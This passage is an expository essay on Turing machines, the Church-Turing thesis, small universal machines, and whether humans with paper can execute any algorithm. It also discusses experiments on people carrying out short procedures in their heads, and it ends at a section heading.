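# Whether humans can execute any algorithm, and what follows for modelling human behaviour as a computable distribution

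## Algorithms, Turing machines and the human computer

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow without insight or judgement. Long multiplication is an algorithm, and so is a routine for putting forms into alphabetical order. In the 1930s, logicians defined algorithms precisely, and one of them, Alan Turing, did so by thinking about people who calculated for a living. Whether a person can execute any algorithm depends largely on what they have available.

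Suppose a woman multiplies 4,738 by 6,295 on paper. She multiplies 4,738 by 5, by 9, by 2 and by 6, writes each result on its own row, one place further left than the row above, and adds the four rows to get 29,825,710. The hardest step is multiplying two single digits and carrying, which she does sixteen times. With two forty-digit numbers she would do it 1,600 times, which would take a bigger sheet of paper and an afternoon but no new skill.

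Without paper, she knows the procedure just as well, but by the time she starts the fourth row she has to remember the eight digits of the question and fourteen digits of finished rows. If she adds the rows as she goes, she can replace those fourteen digits with a seven-digit running total. Most people lose a digit and have to start again. Unaided computation is work like this, done in the head without writing or tools. In aided computation, the same person may write, look things up and take as long as she needs.

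Executing an algorithm means carrying out its steps, not just giving the same answer. Someone who has memorised that 12 times 12 is 144 can give the right answer without multiplying.

### A machine that adds one

General claims about algorithms need an exact definition of a step, which Turing (1936) gave in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His machine, which others later named the Turing machine, has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The tape is as long as the work requires. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite rule table lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. The machine's only memory is its current state and the tape.

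A machine that adds 1 to a number in binary notation needs one working state, which can go by the name "carry", and three rules:

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011 (eleven in decimal) and the machine starts on the right-hand digit. It scans a 1, writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1010 on the tape. It scans another 1, writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1000. It then scans a 0, writes 1 and stops. After three steps, the tape reads 1100, which is twelve. The machine does not use its rule for a blank square here, but it would for 1111, because the carry goes past the left-hand end and the machine has to write a new digit.

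Conventions differ slightly. In Harvey Mudd College's course notes *Turing Machines*, the machine begins at the start of the input, so it would need a second state to move right to the end of the number and turn round, and the same sum would take eight steps. Turing's own example machines print the digits of a number one after another and never stop. He called a number computable if some machine can print its digits in this way, as one can for π and *e*.

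### The universal machine

A rule table is finite, so a string of symbols can describe it completely. In Turing's code, a D followed by some number of As stands for a state, a D followed by some number of Cs stands for a symbol (none for a blank, one for 0, two for 1), and L, R or N gives the movement. The first rule of the adding machine (in the first state, on scanning 1, write 0, go left and remain in the first state) becomes DADCCDCLDA. Turing then replaced each letter with a digit, which turns the entire table into one long whole number, so there are no more machines than whole numbers. There are far more real numbers than whole numbers, so there are some real numbers that no machine computes.

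The coding also lets one machine run another. Turing's universal machine starts with a description of some other machine on its tape. It keeps a written record of what is on that machine's tape, which square the machine is scanning, and what state it is in. For each step, the universal machine finds the current state and symbol in the latest record, searches the description mark by mark for the rule that begins with that pair, and writes a new record with the changes the rule prescribes. Imitating one step takes many steps of its own. The universal machine's own table stays the same whichever machine it runs, so a person who could follow that one table with enough paper could follow any other through it. This is the core of the case for calling people universal too.

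A machine that can run any table cannot always determine whether the table will go on producing digits for ever. Turing argued this by supposing that some machine, a tester, could read any description and report whether the machine described prints digits for ever. A second machine could then go through the whole numbers in order, use the tester to check each as a description, and print the first digit of the output of the first machine that passes, the second digit of the next one's output, and so on. Every stage ends, so this second machine prints for ever and must pass the test. But it also has a description number, and when it reaches that number, it has to run a copy of itself up to the same digit it is trying to print. The copy never produces that digit, so the second machine does not print for ever. This is a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist. Turing went on to show that no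 machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0.

### Turing's clerk

When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a computer was a person. Many thousands of people in business, government and research did numerical work by rote under that job title, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Ludwig Wittgenstein later said of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." The paper's universal machine is a basic logical outline of nearly every modern digital computer, and readers now tend to take the paper to be about devices rather than people.

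Turing modelled a person because he was working on the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, named in his paper's title. The logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked in 1928 for a method that a human being could carry out to determine, for any formula of a basic system of logic, whether the system's rules can prove it. One working method would be enough to show that such a method exists, but to prove that there is none, as Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently did, one needs an account of everything a person could do by rote.

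Turing began with a clerk writing in the squares of a child's arithmetic book. He assumed that the two-dimensional layout is only a convenience and that a single long strip of squares would do. The clerk has a finite number of symbols and a finite number of states of mind that matter to the calculation, since with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a fixed number of squares at once. To take in more she has to look again, as anyone does when checking whether two long rows of nines are the same length. She can shift her attention no more than a fixed distance at a time. In one elementary operation she changes at most one symbol, which must be one she is looking at. What she sees and her state of mind together determine what she does next and her next state of mind.

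The woman multiplying on paper fits this description closely. She looks at the 8 in 4,738 and the 5 in 6,295, writes 0, and goes on to the next digit "carrying 4". "Carrying 4" is a state of mind in Turing's sense, because it is everything she has to remember between one look at the paper and the next.

A machine that does the clerk's work is then straightforward to build. It has one state for each relevant state of mind and one rule for each combination of state and view. This machine may need to scan several squares at once and move several squares at a time, but an ordinary Turing machine can do the same through a series of single moves.

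Turing gave a second version of the argument for readers who may doubt that a state of mind can be matched to a row in a table. In this version, a clerk does one step at a sitting and then goes away, leaving herself a note that explains how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then hold the entire state of the calculation, so she need not remember anything between sittings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if states of mind are far richer than any mechanism, a finite table can still record what the clerk does in each case, as long as there are finitely many states of mind and finitely many possible views of the paper.

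Several logicians have doubted parts of Turing's analysis. Robin Gandy, who was Turing's student, thought Turing moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich asked how we can be certain that a string of symbols can encode every structure a calculation might use. Kurt Gödel objected that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Gödel's objection is stronger against a mathematician who invents new methods as she works than against the clerk Turing described, who follows instructions fixed in advance.

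### The Church-Turing thesis

Logicians' usual term for what the clerk follows is an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions that a method has to meet to count as one:

1. It consists of finitely many exact instructions, each of finite length.
2. Carried out without a slip, it delivers the result after finitely many steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
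4. It calls for no insight, intuition or ingenuity from the person doing the work.

A method that a human can carry out in principle may be impractical. The truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of elementary logic is true whatever the truth or falsity of its parts, meets all four conditions, but the table doubles in length with each added variable. A formula with twenty variables needs 1,048,576 rows.

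The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is an effective method. The converse, that there is an effective method for every function a Turing machine can compute, is much easier to establish. A machine's rule table is itself a set of exact instructions, and a person can follow it without understanding its purpose. The converse is the part that bears on whether people can execute any algorithm, while the thesis itself sets an upper limit on what they can do by rote.

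Most logicians accept the thesis, partly because very different attempts to define effective calculation, by Church, Turing, Emil Post and others, all produced the same class of functions. Georg Kreisel pointed out that such agreement cannot rule out a shared mistake. An earlier and narrower candidate, the primitive recursive functions, looked promising in the 1920s until Ackermann described a function outside the class that people can calculate. Turing's analysis of the clerk is the stronger argument because it starts from what a calculating person does. It is still not a proof, and Turing wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". His analysis shows only that the thesis follows if his description of the clerk is right.

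None of this implies that a mind is a machine, though distinguished writers have read it that way or nearly so. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects examples. Daniel Dennett credited Turing with proving that the universal machine can compute whatever any computer of any design can compute, and Paul and Patricia Churchland took his results to cover every systematic pattern of response to the environment. Turing proved that the universal machine can do whatever any Turing machine can do, and he argued that this includes everything a clerk can do by rote. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, draw on Gandy to show how far the argument depends on the clerk being human, because she writes one symbol at a time, whereas a machine might print any number at once. The thesis doesn't cover everything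 humans do either, since the fourth condition excludes whatever they do by insight, by habit or on a whim. Whether a Turing machine could reproduce the workings of a brain is an empirical question about physics and biology.

### What people will do next

Turing's clerk is predictable in a strong sense, because her state of mind and the symbols in front of her leave only one thing for her to do. (Turing also described "choice machines", which pause at certain points for an outside operator to decide, and set them aside.) People who are not following an algorithm leave more room. Suppose a thousand English speakers read the words "She poured the coffee into the" and write down the next word. Perhaps 600 of them write "cup", 250 "mug" and 50 "sink", and the rest scatter over other words. The numbers are invented, but any real group would produce some such list. A list of possible continuations,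 with a probability for each given what came before, is a conditional distribution. In symbols,

P(cup | She poured the coffee into the) = 0.6,

where the upright bar means "given". A different prompt brings a different list: if the sentence begins "The coffee was stone cold, so", then "sink" gains at the expense of "cup".

The prompt can also be a multiplication problem, such as "4,738 × 6,295 =". If the people answering have paper and patience, nearly all the probability should fall on the correct answer, 29,825,710. If they have to answer from their heads within a minute, the probability will spread over many wrong numbers in a pattern, because some mistakes are more common than others. The distribution is computable, roughly, if an algorithm could calculate these probabilities to any desired precision. The Church-Turing thesis does not settle whether such an algorithm exists.

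The question became practical with language models, the programs behind chatbots. In the first and longest part of its training, a language model receives a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the continuation the writer chose, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Some of that text records people working through algorithms, including their crossings-out and mistakes, but much more of it gives only the answers they reached.

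## The argument that people can execute any algorithm

The case for calling people universal starts from the one fixed table that lets a universal machine run any other. It needs three premises:

1. A person can reliably follow a small rule table.
2. Some universal machines have very small rule tables.
3. A person can have more paper and more time whenever the work requires them.

A person with paper can run anything a Turing machine can run, which by the Church-Turing thesis includes every algorithm. She first needs the algorithm written on the paper in the universal machine's code. She can write it herself, because the encoding is mechanical work, like turning rules into strings of Ds, As and Cs.

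### How small a universal table can be

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked in 1956 how few states and symbols a universal machine could have. Marvin Minsky, one of the first AI researchers, found one with seven states and four symbols in 1962, and others have since improved on it. These are the smallest known machines of the standard kind, which have a single tape that is blank apart from the input:

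| States | Symbols | Combinations of state and symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 |

*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the search for the smallest universal machines. Neary and Woods found the ones with two, three, four and five symbols. Yurii Rogozhin found the one with four states and six symbols, which never uses two of its combinations of state and symbol, so its table has only 22 rules. Nobody has found a standard universal machine with fewer rules. There is a lower limit, because mathematicians have proved that no machine with one state is universal, and neither is any machine with two symbols and two or three states, if one rule is set aside for stopping.

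Tables this small work by imitating something even simpler than a Turing machine. The logician Emil Post invented tag systems in the 1920s. A 2-tag system works on a row of letters. At each step it reads the leftmost letter, adds the string that its rule gives for that letter to the right-hand end, and deletes the two leftmost letters. Suppose the rules are that *a* adds *bc*, *b* adds *a*, and *c* adds *aaa*. Starting from three *a*'s, the row goes through these stages:

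aaa → abc → cbc → caaa → aaaaa

Three *a*'s have become five. The same rules halve any even number of *a*'s and turn any odd number *n* above one into (3*n* + 1)/2. A person could apply them without noticing that she was doing arithmetic. Minsky and John Cocke showed that 2-tag systems can simulate any Turing machine, so a table that can run every 2-tag system is universal.

Even smaller tables are enough if the tape does not have to start out blank. The best-known case is Rule 110, which acts on a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours, so the whole table has eight entries:

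| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 110, the row 000001, with 0s on either side, is followed by 000011, 000111, 001101, 011111 and 110001. A child could work out more rows on squared paper. Neary and Woods built three Turing machines that simulate Rule 110: one with two states and four symbols, one with three states and three symbols, and one with six states and two symbols.

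But Rule 110 is universal only if the row carries one pattern repeated endlessly to the left of the input and another repeated endlessly to the right. A person can fill these in as she goes, since a cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step. However, preparing the tape this way reduces what the machine's rules have to do. Neary and Woods explain that a machine with endless copies of its program on the tape can mark up one copy and move on to a fresh one, so its table needs no rules for cleaning up. The smallest machines of this kind also never stop, so the person has to know how to recognise the answer. One machine with two states and three symbols counts as universal only if the starting tape may hold a pattern that never repeats, which raises the question of how much of the computing went into preparing the tape.

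None of this affects the 22-rule machine, which starts on a tape that is blank except for the input. The premise about small tables is therefore true even without a generous definition of universality.

### Following the table

To take one step with the 22-rule table, a person finds the rule for her current state and the symbol in front of her, writes a symbol, moves one square and remembers which of four states comes next. She can mark the state's name with a coin if she does not trust her memory. An attentive adult can do this, so the premise is very likely true for a single step.

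Many people do much harder things of the same kind. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) points out that people learn Turing machines, Rule 110 and general-purpose programming languages, all of which are universal, and can reason about how they behave. The paper adds that people could not do this unless they were universal themselves. This doesn't follow, because everyone who has used a programming language has used it on a finite number of programs of limited length, and a system much weaker than a universal machine could handle all of those. People's skill with these languages does support the argument's premise that they can follow unfamiliar formal rules from a written description.

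People make mistakes at some rate, and one wrong symbol can spoil everything after it, so the word "reliably" matters more as the run gets longer. The argument sets these mistakes aside. Casares (2015) does so openly in *Syntax Evolution*, where his list of devices that can compute anything computable includes a mathematician who is "error free and eternal". The premise is therefore about what the rules require of a person at each step, and it can't be used to predict how a million steps would go.

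A person can run a particular algorithm without the universal table. Anyone who can follow 22 written rules can follow 2,200 by looking down a longer list, and using the algorithm's own table would be much quicker. The universal table is useful for showing that more complicated algorithms require no further mental ability, since one routine that a person could learn in a morning is enough to run all of them.

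### Paper and time without a fixed limit

A computation that stops uses only finitely many squares of a Turing machine's tape, although textbooks often describe the tape as infinite. So a person carrying out the computation must be able to get more paper whenever they need it, but they don't need an infinite stock. For every algorithm and every input on which it stops, some finite amount of paper and time is enough, but no single amount is enough for all algorithms and inputs.

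Casares asks why only humans evolved the ability to execute any algorithm. He uses the standard term "Turing complete" for a device that can compute whatever any Turing machine can. He grants that people are Turing complete only if they have enough external memory and time, but he treats these as outside conditions that do not affect computing capacity, just as running out of ink does not show that someone cannot write. This is a reasonable use of "capacity", and it means that a person can have the capacity to run an algorithm that no human will ever finish.

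niplav (2024), a blogger who denies that humans are Turing machines, still accepts that a person with enough time, pen and paper could execute every algorithm, provided there is no limit on how much computation the matter in the universe can perform. If there is such a limit, almost all computations are out of reach. But they are out of reach for every machine as well, so this gives no reason to rank people below computers.

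Working through a universal table also takes time. Cocke and Minsky's method of imitating Turing machines wrote numbers as rows of marks, so a million took a million marks instead of twenty binary digits, and the work grew exponentially. Neary and Woods showed that the smallest universal machines do not have to be this slow, which had been in doubt for decades. If the original machine takes *t* steps, the small machines that imitate 2-tag systems, including the one with 22 rules, need a number of steps that grows no faster than *t*⁴(log *t*)². For somewhat larger universal machines, the bound is *t*².

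These formulas omit constant factors, which may be large, but they show roughly how much the running times differ. If the constant is one and the logarithm is base 2, a computation of 100 steps takes up to 4.4 billion steps on the small machine, or 140 years at one step per second. The larger kind of machine would need 10,000 steps, which is under three hours, and following the algorithm's own table would take 100 seconds. The premise about paper and time allows all three.

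### Running a program and understanding it

The three premises support only the claim that people can follow a universal table. Those who call humans universal may instead mean that humans can form a concept of any computation, that they can devise and analyse programs as well as run them, or that they can understand anything at all.

Rule and Piantadosi distinguish most of these meanings because their argument depends on one of the stronger ones. They are replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a new concept. Fodor thought that a person learns what a word means by testing a guess about its meaning, and that she cannot make the right guess unless she can already express the concept. Rule and Piantadosi answer that a universal system can already express every possible computation. If the mind is such a system and its concepts are computations, then learning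 a concept must consist of something other than gaining the power to express something new.

They say they mean more than following the rules of a universal system such as Rule 110. They also distinguish their claim from the claim that a person can form a concept of any computation, which they think is probably true as well. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a concept. "Whatever the machine with description number 40,321 computes" picks out a computation, and anyone can form the same phrase for any other number. If forming such a phrase is enough, people with paper do have a concept of every computation, but only in a very weak sense. If having the concept means knowing what the program does, then neither executing a program nor having a concept of it guarantees the other. A person can follow the rules without knowing what the program does, as the example of the *a*'s, *b*'s and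 *c*'s shows, and can know exactly what it would be to factor a thousand-digit number without being able to finish the job.

Rule and Piantadosi mean that human minds can devise, execute and analyse "effectively any computation", including those behind movement, perception and concepts. This is stronger than the claim about the table because it covers more than execution. The evidence is that programmers write and debug programs of every sort. Turing's analysis of the clerk doesn't support this stronger claim, because it covers only effective methods, which require no ingenuity, and devising a program does.

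Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on producing digits for ever. If people analyse programs by following an algorithm, the same limit applies to them. If they do it in some other way, their ability to run any Turing machine is no evidence that they can analyse any program. So the claim that people can analyse any program is plausible only if "analyse" means working out something about a program, not answering every question about it.

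Rule and Piantadosi agree with the objection that real minds have limited memory and time and so cannot express every computation, and they describe how learning raises the limit. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot directly express an idea that takes six. But if it first forms two groups of three and names each group, it can combine the two names to express all six. Psychologists call this chunking. By naming chunks made of earlier chunks, a mind can build very complex ideas while handling only a few items at a time. However, it has to store every name together with what it stands for, and human long-term memory is finite. Chunking therefore raises the limit a great deal but does not remove it, so it cannot replace paper as external memory.

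The most ambitious claim comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If our brains lack something else, then part of the world has no explanation, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. In an interview that niplav quotes, he says that brains are Turing complete and that people can increase their speed and memory to match anything else in the universe.

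The first half of the dilemma treats memory in a notebook as though it were memory in the head. A person can run a program without understanding it at all. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. A person can also understand why a sorting routine must finish without ever running it on a billion names.

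The second half assumes that people could grasp every explanation. But some explanation might require a mind to see at once how thousands of ideas bear on one another. Storing the ideas in a notebook would not enable its owner to see the connections. Deutsch could answer that people might one day enlarge their brains, and perhaps they will, but that would be a claim about a future kind of person. His view may be right, but it rests on a belief about how explicable the world is, which results about rule tables neither support nor undermine.

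### A finite brain

niplav's first reaction to the claim that humans are Turing machines is that they cannot be, because they have no infinite tape. A system that can be in only finitely many conditions, and has nothing to write on, is a finite-state machine, the weakest of the standard types of abstract machine. Letting chance decide between several possible next states does not make it any stronger, since a larger finite-state machine without chance can recognise the same patterns.

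This is also true of every laptop. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory stores about 137 billion bits, so its memory alone has 2¹³⁷'⁴³⁸'⁹⁵³'⁴⁷² possible states, a number about 41 billion digits long. Nobody could write out a table with a row for each state, and even if someone had the table, it would be a poor way to learn that the laptop was sorting names.

Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, explains that the finite-state description leaves out what matters, which is how a system behaves when it gets more memory. The number of states it can be in now does not determine this. For any task fixed in advance, some finite-state machine does it perfectly, so the difference appears only when the task changes. A device that stores the products of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers can multiply 4,738 by 6,295 as correctly as a woman doing long multiplication on paper.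 It cannot answer a five-digit problem, whereas she just needs a wider sheet. A laptop is like her in this respect, because the same program can carry on if someone plugs in another disk.

The objection also does not affect the argument's conclusion, which is about people with paper. As niplav notes, it applies only to a person regarded as a closed system. It does apply to unaided computation, where memory cannot grow when the work requires it. But calling a person "finite-state" does not specify the limit, which could be eight digits or eight billion.

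Some cognitive scientists believe that the brain has something like a Turing machine's tape. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (Trettenbrein, 2016) reports Charles Gallistel and Adam King's argument that a brain needs a memory in which it can write symbols, find them again and read them back. They suspect that molecules inside nerve cells provide this memory, rather than the connections between cells. In their view, even insects have such a memory, because insect navigation requires the powers of a Turing machine.

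If Gallistel and King are right, people have the design of a Turing machine even without paper, though their tape is still finite. Ants would have this design too, which conflicts with Casares's claim that humans are the only Turing-complete species. But Granger warns against drawing this kind of conclusion from navigation. Ants might navigate using a large finite-state machine with the necessary responses built in, in which case they would fail abruptly on a new task that was no harder. An experimenter would have to keep changing the task to tell such a machine from a Turing machine.

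### The paper and the tulip

If people need paper to be universal, their universality may come from the paper. Granger comes close to this view when he writes that a human with pencil and paper is "not at all the same thing" as a human without them. In the card game Concentration, players turn over cards two at a time and try to remember where the matching ones are. They make plenty of mistakes, but anyone could play without error using a pencil and paper.

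But paper computes nothing by itself. A person and paper are universal in combination, as are the finite-state machine and tape that make up a Turing machine. Without the tape, only the finite-state machine is left. So if depending on paper disqualified a person with paper from being universal, depending on a tape would disqualify a Turing machine too.

The objection does show how little the person has to contribute. Since 22 rules are enough, a simple device made of gears could take her place. Neary and Woods describe a more extreme case, a machine from the 1970s with two states and three symbols that moves around an unlimited patterned floor and never writes anything. Each block of the pattern contains the entire program, and the machine's position on the floor serves as its memory. For example, the fifth block along and the third block up represents the numbers 5 and 3. Someone walking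 across the floor by the same rules would be part of a universal computer but would do very little.

niplav pushes this further with a tulip. If someone arranged its surroundings with enough care, a tulip could grow in just the right directions, knock over the right objects, lift others with its roots and produce offspring to do parts of the work, and in this way it could execute any program. It may seem like cheating to arrange everything for the tulip's benefit, but the argument about people puts them in a room with unlimited pens and paper. The tulip needs a much more exact arrangement, which niplav considers a difference of degree and not of kind.

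The reply depends on what the arranger has to do. If he has to work out each step of the program to know which way the tulip should grow next, he is doing the computing and the tulip only records it. If he sets everything up once and can then run a new program by changing only a written description, he has built a universal computer with plant parts for switches, and niplav is right that it would be universal in the same sense as a person with paper. But the set-up would be enormous, and someone would have to design it for the tulip. A person needs a pencil, paper and a page of instructions in a language she already speaks. She can fetch more paper herself, notice when she has gone wrong, and switch to a different algorithm when someone hands her another page.

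The tulip objection therefore refutes the idea that humans are special because they are universal with the right help, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about people with paper. niplav suspects that humans have some weaker kind of generality that other physical systems lack or have less of, but knows of no definition of it, and gives the confidence in the whole essay as "unlikely". A definition might start from how much help a system needs before it can run a new program.

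### Granger's nested stacks

Granger himself argues that human thought, without the aid of paper, matches a type of machine that is stronger than a finite-state machine and well short of a Turing machine. Abstract machines differ in their memory. One of the simplest kinds of memory is a stack, which works like a pile of notes where only the top note can be reached. A machine with one stack can check that a row of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s, by adding a note for every *a* and removing one for every *b*. It cannot then check for an equal number of *c*'s, because the pile is gone. A nested-stack machine, which can keep stacks inside its stack, can do this too. A Turing machine can do far more, because it can go back to any square of its tape and rewrite it.

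The main evidence for the proposal comes from grammar. In the English phrase "the mouse the cat chased escaped", the last noun goes with the first verb, which is the order in which notes come off a pile. Swiss German allows a different order, roughly "we the children Hans the house let help paint", where the children go with "let", Hans with "help" and the house with "paint". If such sentences can be of any length, no machine with a single ordinary stack can handle them all. From the 1980s onwards, several groups of linguists, some of them bitter rivals, worked out what kind of grammar human languages need, and nested-stack machines can handle all the grammars they proposed. Studies of animal calls have found nothing that requires more than a single ordinary stack, and birdsong seems to need no stack at all.

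Granger adds an argument from anatomy. The size of a primate's brain closely predicts the sizes of its parts. For example, an area at the front called area 10 takes up about 0.74 per cent of a bonobo's brain and 1.2 per cent of a human's, as the general formula predicts. Human brains therefore seem to be enlarged ape brains with no new parts, so Granger looks for a mechanism that changes what a brain can do as it grows. He suggests that the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, acts as a stack. As an animal learns its way through a place, cells there fire in sequence, and they later replay the sequence forwards and backwards, much as items are added to a stack and then removed. In humans the cortex has far outgrown the hippocampus, and he conjectures that it can now keep stacks within stacks. He also has a mathematical reason to expect the growth in ability to stop there, because nested-stack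 machines are the strongest that use a single stack, and anything stronger needs access to several separate stacks at once.

The grammatical evidence is solid, but it concerns the sentences people accept, and Granger acknowledges that most other human abilities are very hard to measure in this way. A language could also use only part of its speakers' abilities. Casares starts from the same finding about grammar and reaches the opposite conclusion, that people are Turing complete and can compute far more than their syntax requires. The account of the hippocampus is a hypothesis, and the mathematics shows where development might naturally pause without showing that it did. A nested-stack machine also has unlimited memory, as a Turing machine does, so even if Granger has found the right type of machine, an unaided person would be a limited version of it, because she can keep only so much in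 mind.

The proposal is also compatible with the argument from small rule tables, because Granger accepts that paper changes what a person can compute. The objections don't refute that argument's conclusion that a person who made no mistakes and had enough paper and time could follow any algorithm to its answer, on any input on which it stops. Experiments would have to show how far actual people get, with or without paper.

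## Experiments on running procedures in the head

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied unaided computation by giving people short procedures to carry out without paper. Most of the experiments had few participants, and none of the procedures below has more than about a dozen steps, but the results show where people begin to fail.

### A program of three or four steps

Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues taught people the parts of a tiny programming language and then asked them to run programs they had not practised (*Reasoning with programs in replay*, preprint, October 2025). They recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 29.

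On the first day, participants learned 12 pictures and which pictures could follow which. On the second day, they learned that each picture stood for an instruction about a cartoon face. The face was round or spiky, had hands or feet, and wore a crown or a fedora. Half the pictures were "swap" instructions, which changed one of these features, and half were "branch" instructions, which used one of the features to choose the next picture. On the third day, participants ran whole programs while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity.

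Suppose the screen shows the newspaper and a spiky face with feet and a crown. The newspaper means "swap the hat", so the participant changes the crown to a fedora in her mind and moves on to the spaceship. The spaceship means "branch on the hat". The face now has a fedora, so she goes to the piano; if it still had a crown, she would go to a key instead. She follows the piano's instruction and continues until she reaches a marker that means "end". She has up to 20 seconds, and the screen shows only the starting picture and face throughout. She then answers two yes-or-no questions about which pictures or faces came up along the way and at the end.

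Because the branch depends on the result of the swap, a participant can't find the path from the face on the screen alone. Participants had practised single steps with the faces but had never chained them, and they received no feedback on their answers. They still did better than chance on every type of question. They were slower and less accurate on four-step programs than on three-step ones. More swaps led to more mistakes about the face, and more branches led to more mistakes about the pictures along the way. These results are good evidence that participants were executing the programs.

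The researchers also trained software to recognise the brain activity for each picture, and searched for the same activity while participants were thinking. Activity for the pictures on the correct path recurred in sequence, with about 80 milliseconds between pictures. Neuroscientists call this replay, and first found it in sleeping animals, whose brain cells repeated the activity from routes the animals had taken while awake. In this experiment, replay of the correct path appeared only on trials that the participant went on to answer correctly. The less accurate half of the group replayed wrong paths as well. Activity representing the instruction followed activity for its picture by about 60 milliseconds, and after a swap, activity representing the face's new feature appeared 110 to 120 milliseconds later.

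However, 80 milliseconds is not the time it takes to carry out a step. A sequence of four pictures at that rate lasts a quarter of a second, and participants had to spend at least five seconds on each program. The replay also ran mostly from later pictures to earlier ones, the reverse of the order needed to execute the program. Veselic and colleagues note that backward replay in rats often seems to strengthen what the animal has just learned, and they acknowledge not having shown that replay causes people to execute the program. Showing this would require disrupting the replay and seeing whether accuracy fell.

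The experiment is also a limited test of generality. Twelve pictures and eight possible faces make only 96 combinations, so a table with 96 rows could reproduce everything the participants did. The participants could, however, combine separately learned steps, including conditional ones, into a sequence of up to four.

### From one step to the next

A Turing machine finishes each step before it starts the next. *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) tested whether people do the same on a two-step algorithm. Participants saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and then judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five.

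Across four experiments, participants seemed to start the second step before finishing the first, and to start it with the wrong number. If the digit is 4 and the instruction is to add two, the answer is "larger", because 6 is larger than 5. But people start by comparing 4 with 5, which pushes them towards "smaller" until they have the sum. Participants could carry out either operation on a digit they had not consciously seen, but could chain the two only when they were conscious of it. Sackur and Dehaene conclude that chaining is "slow, effortful, imperfect".

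*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) offers a theory of why this might be so. Within a single step, such as recognising a digit or recalling that 4 and 2 make 6, huge numbers of nerve cells work at the same time. The result goes to a slower system that selects one next step at a time. In this system, groups of nerve cells compete by building up activity for different steps. *The effects of Beta-Endorphin* (Veening and Barendregt, 2015) notes that the main difference from Turing's machine is that a network of nerve cells replaces the explicit rule table. It also uses the theory to explain how a noisy brain can calculate accurately. If each step ends in one of a few distinct results, small disturbances don't build up, just as a CD avoids the crackle of a vinyl record.

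This is a theory of how the brain puts steps in order. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't imply that people have the unlimited memory of a Turing machine.

According to *The Brain's Router*, which describes a computer simulation of such a system, people take 100 to 500 milliseconds per step when they combine mental operations in a new way. At that rate, a person can complete 120 to 600 elementary steps in a minute. Applying one rule of a Turing machine would take several of these steps, because the person has to find the rule, change a symbol, move and remember the new state.

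People also have to keep the procedure itself ready to use. In an experiment by the psychologist Gordon Logan, participants memorised a list of judgements to make about a series of numbers, such as whether the first was high or low and whether the second was odd or even. They responded slowly to the first number, quickly to the next two, and slowly again to the fourth and the seventh. Logan inferred that they could prepare only three judgements at a time, because people can hold and manipulate only a few items at once in working memory.

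Farooqui, Gezici and Manly (2023), in *Chunking of Control*, suspected that working memory was not the only cause, so they gave people sequences of eight or more demanding trials with no list to remember. In an earlier experiment of this kind, each trial showed two numbers side by side. If the border was blue, the participant chose the number with the smaller value, and if it was green, the one in smaller print. The colour appeared only with the numbers, so nobody could plan ahead. The participants in the 2023 experiments still broke the long sequences into shorter runs and showed signs of starting afresh with each run. The runs were longer when the trials were easier.

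This suggests a limit on how long people can follow a single plan, even when they have nothing to store. The limit slows people down but doesn't stop them. In the earlier experiment, the first response of each run was more than 150 milliseconds slower than the others but no less accurate. A Turing machine has no such delay, because its rule table is always available.

### How much a person can hold

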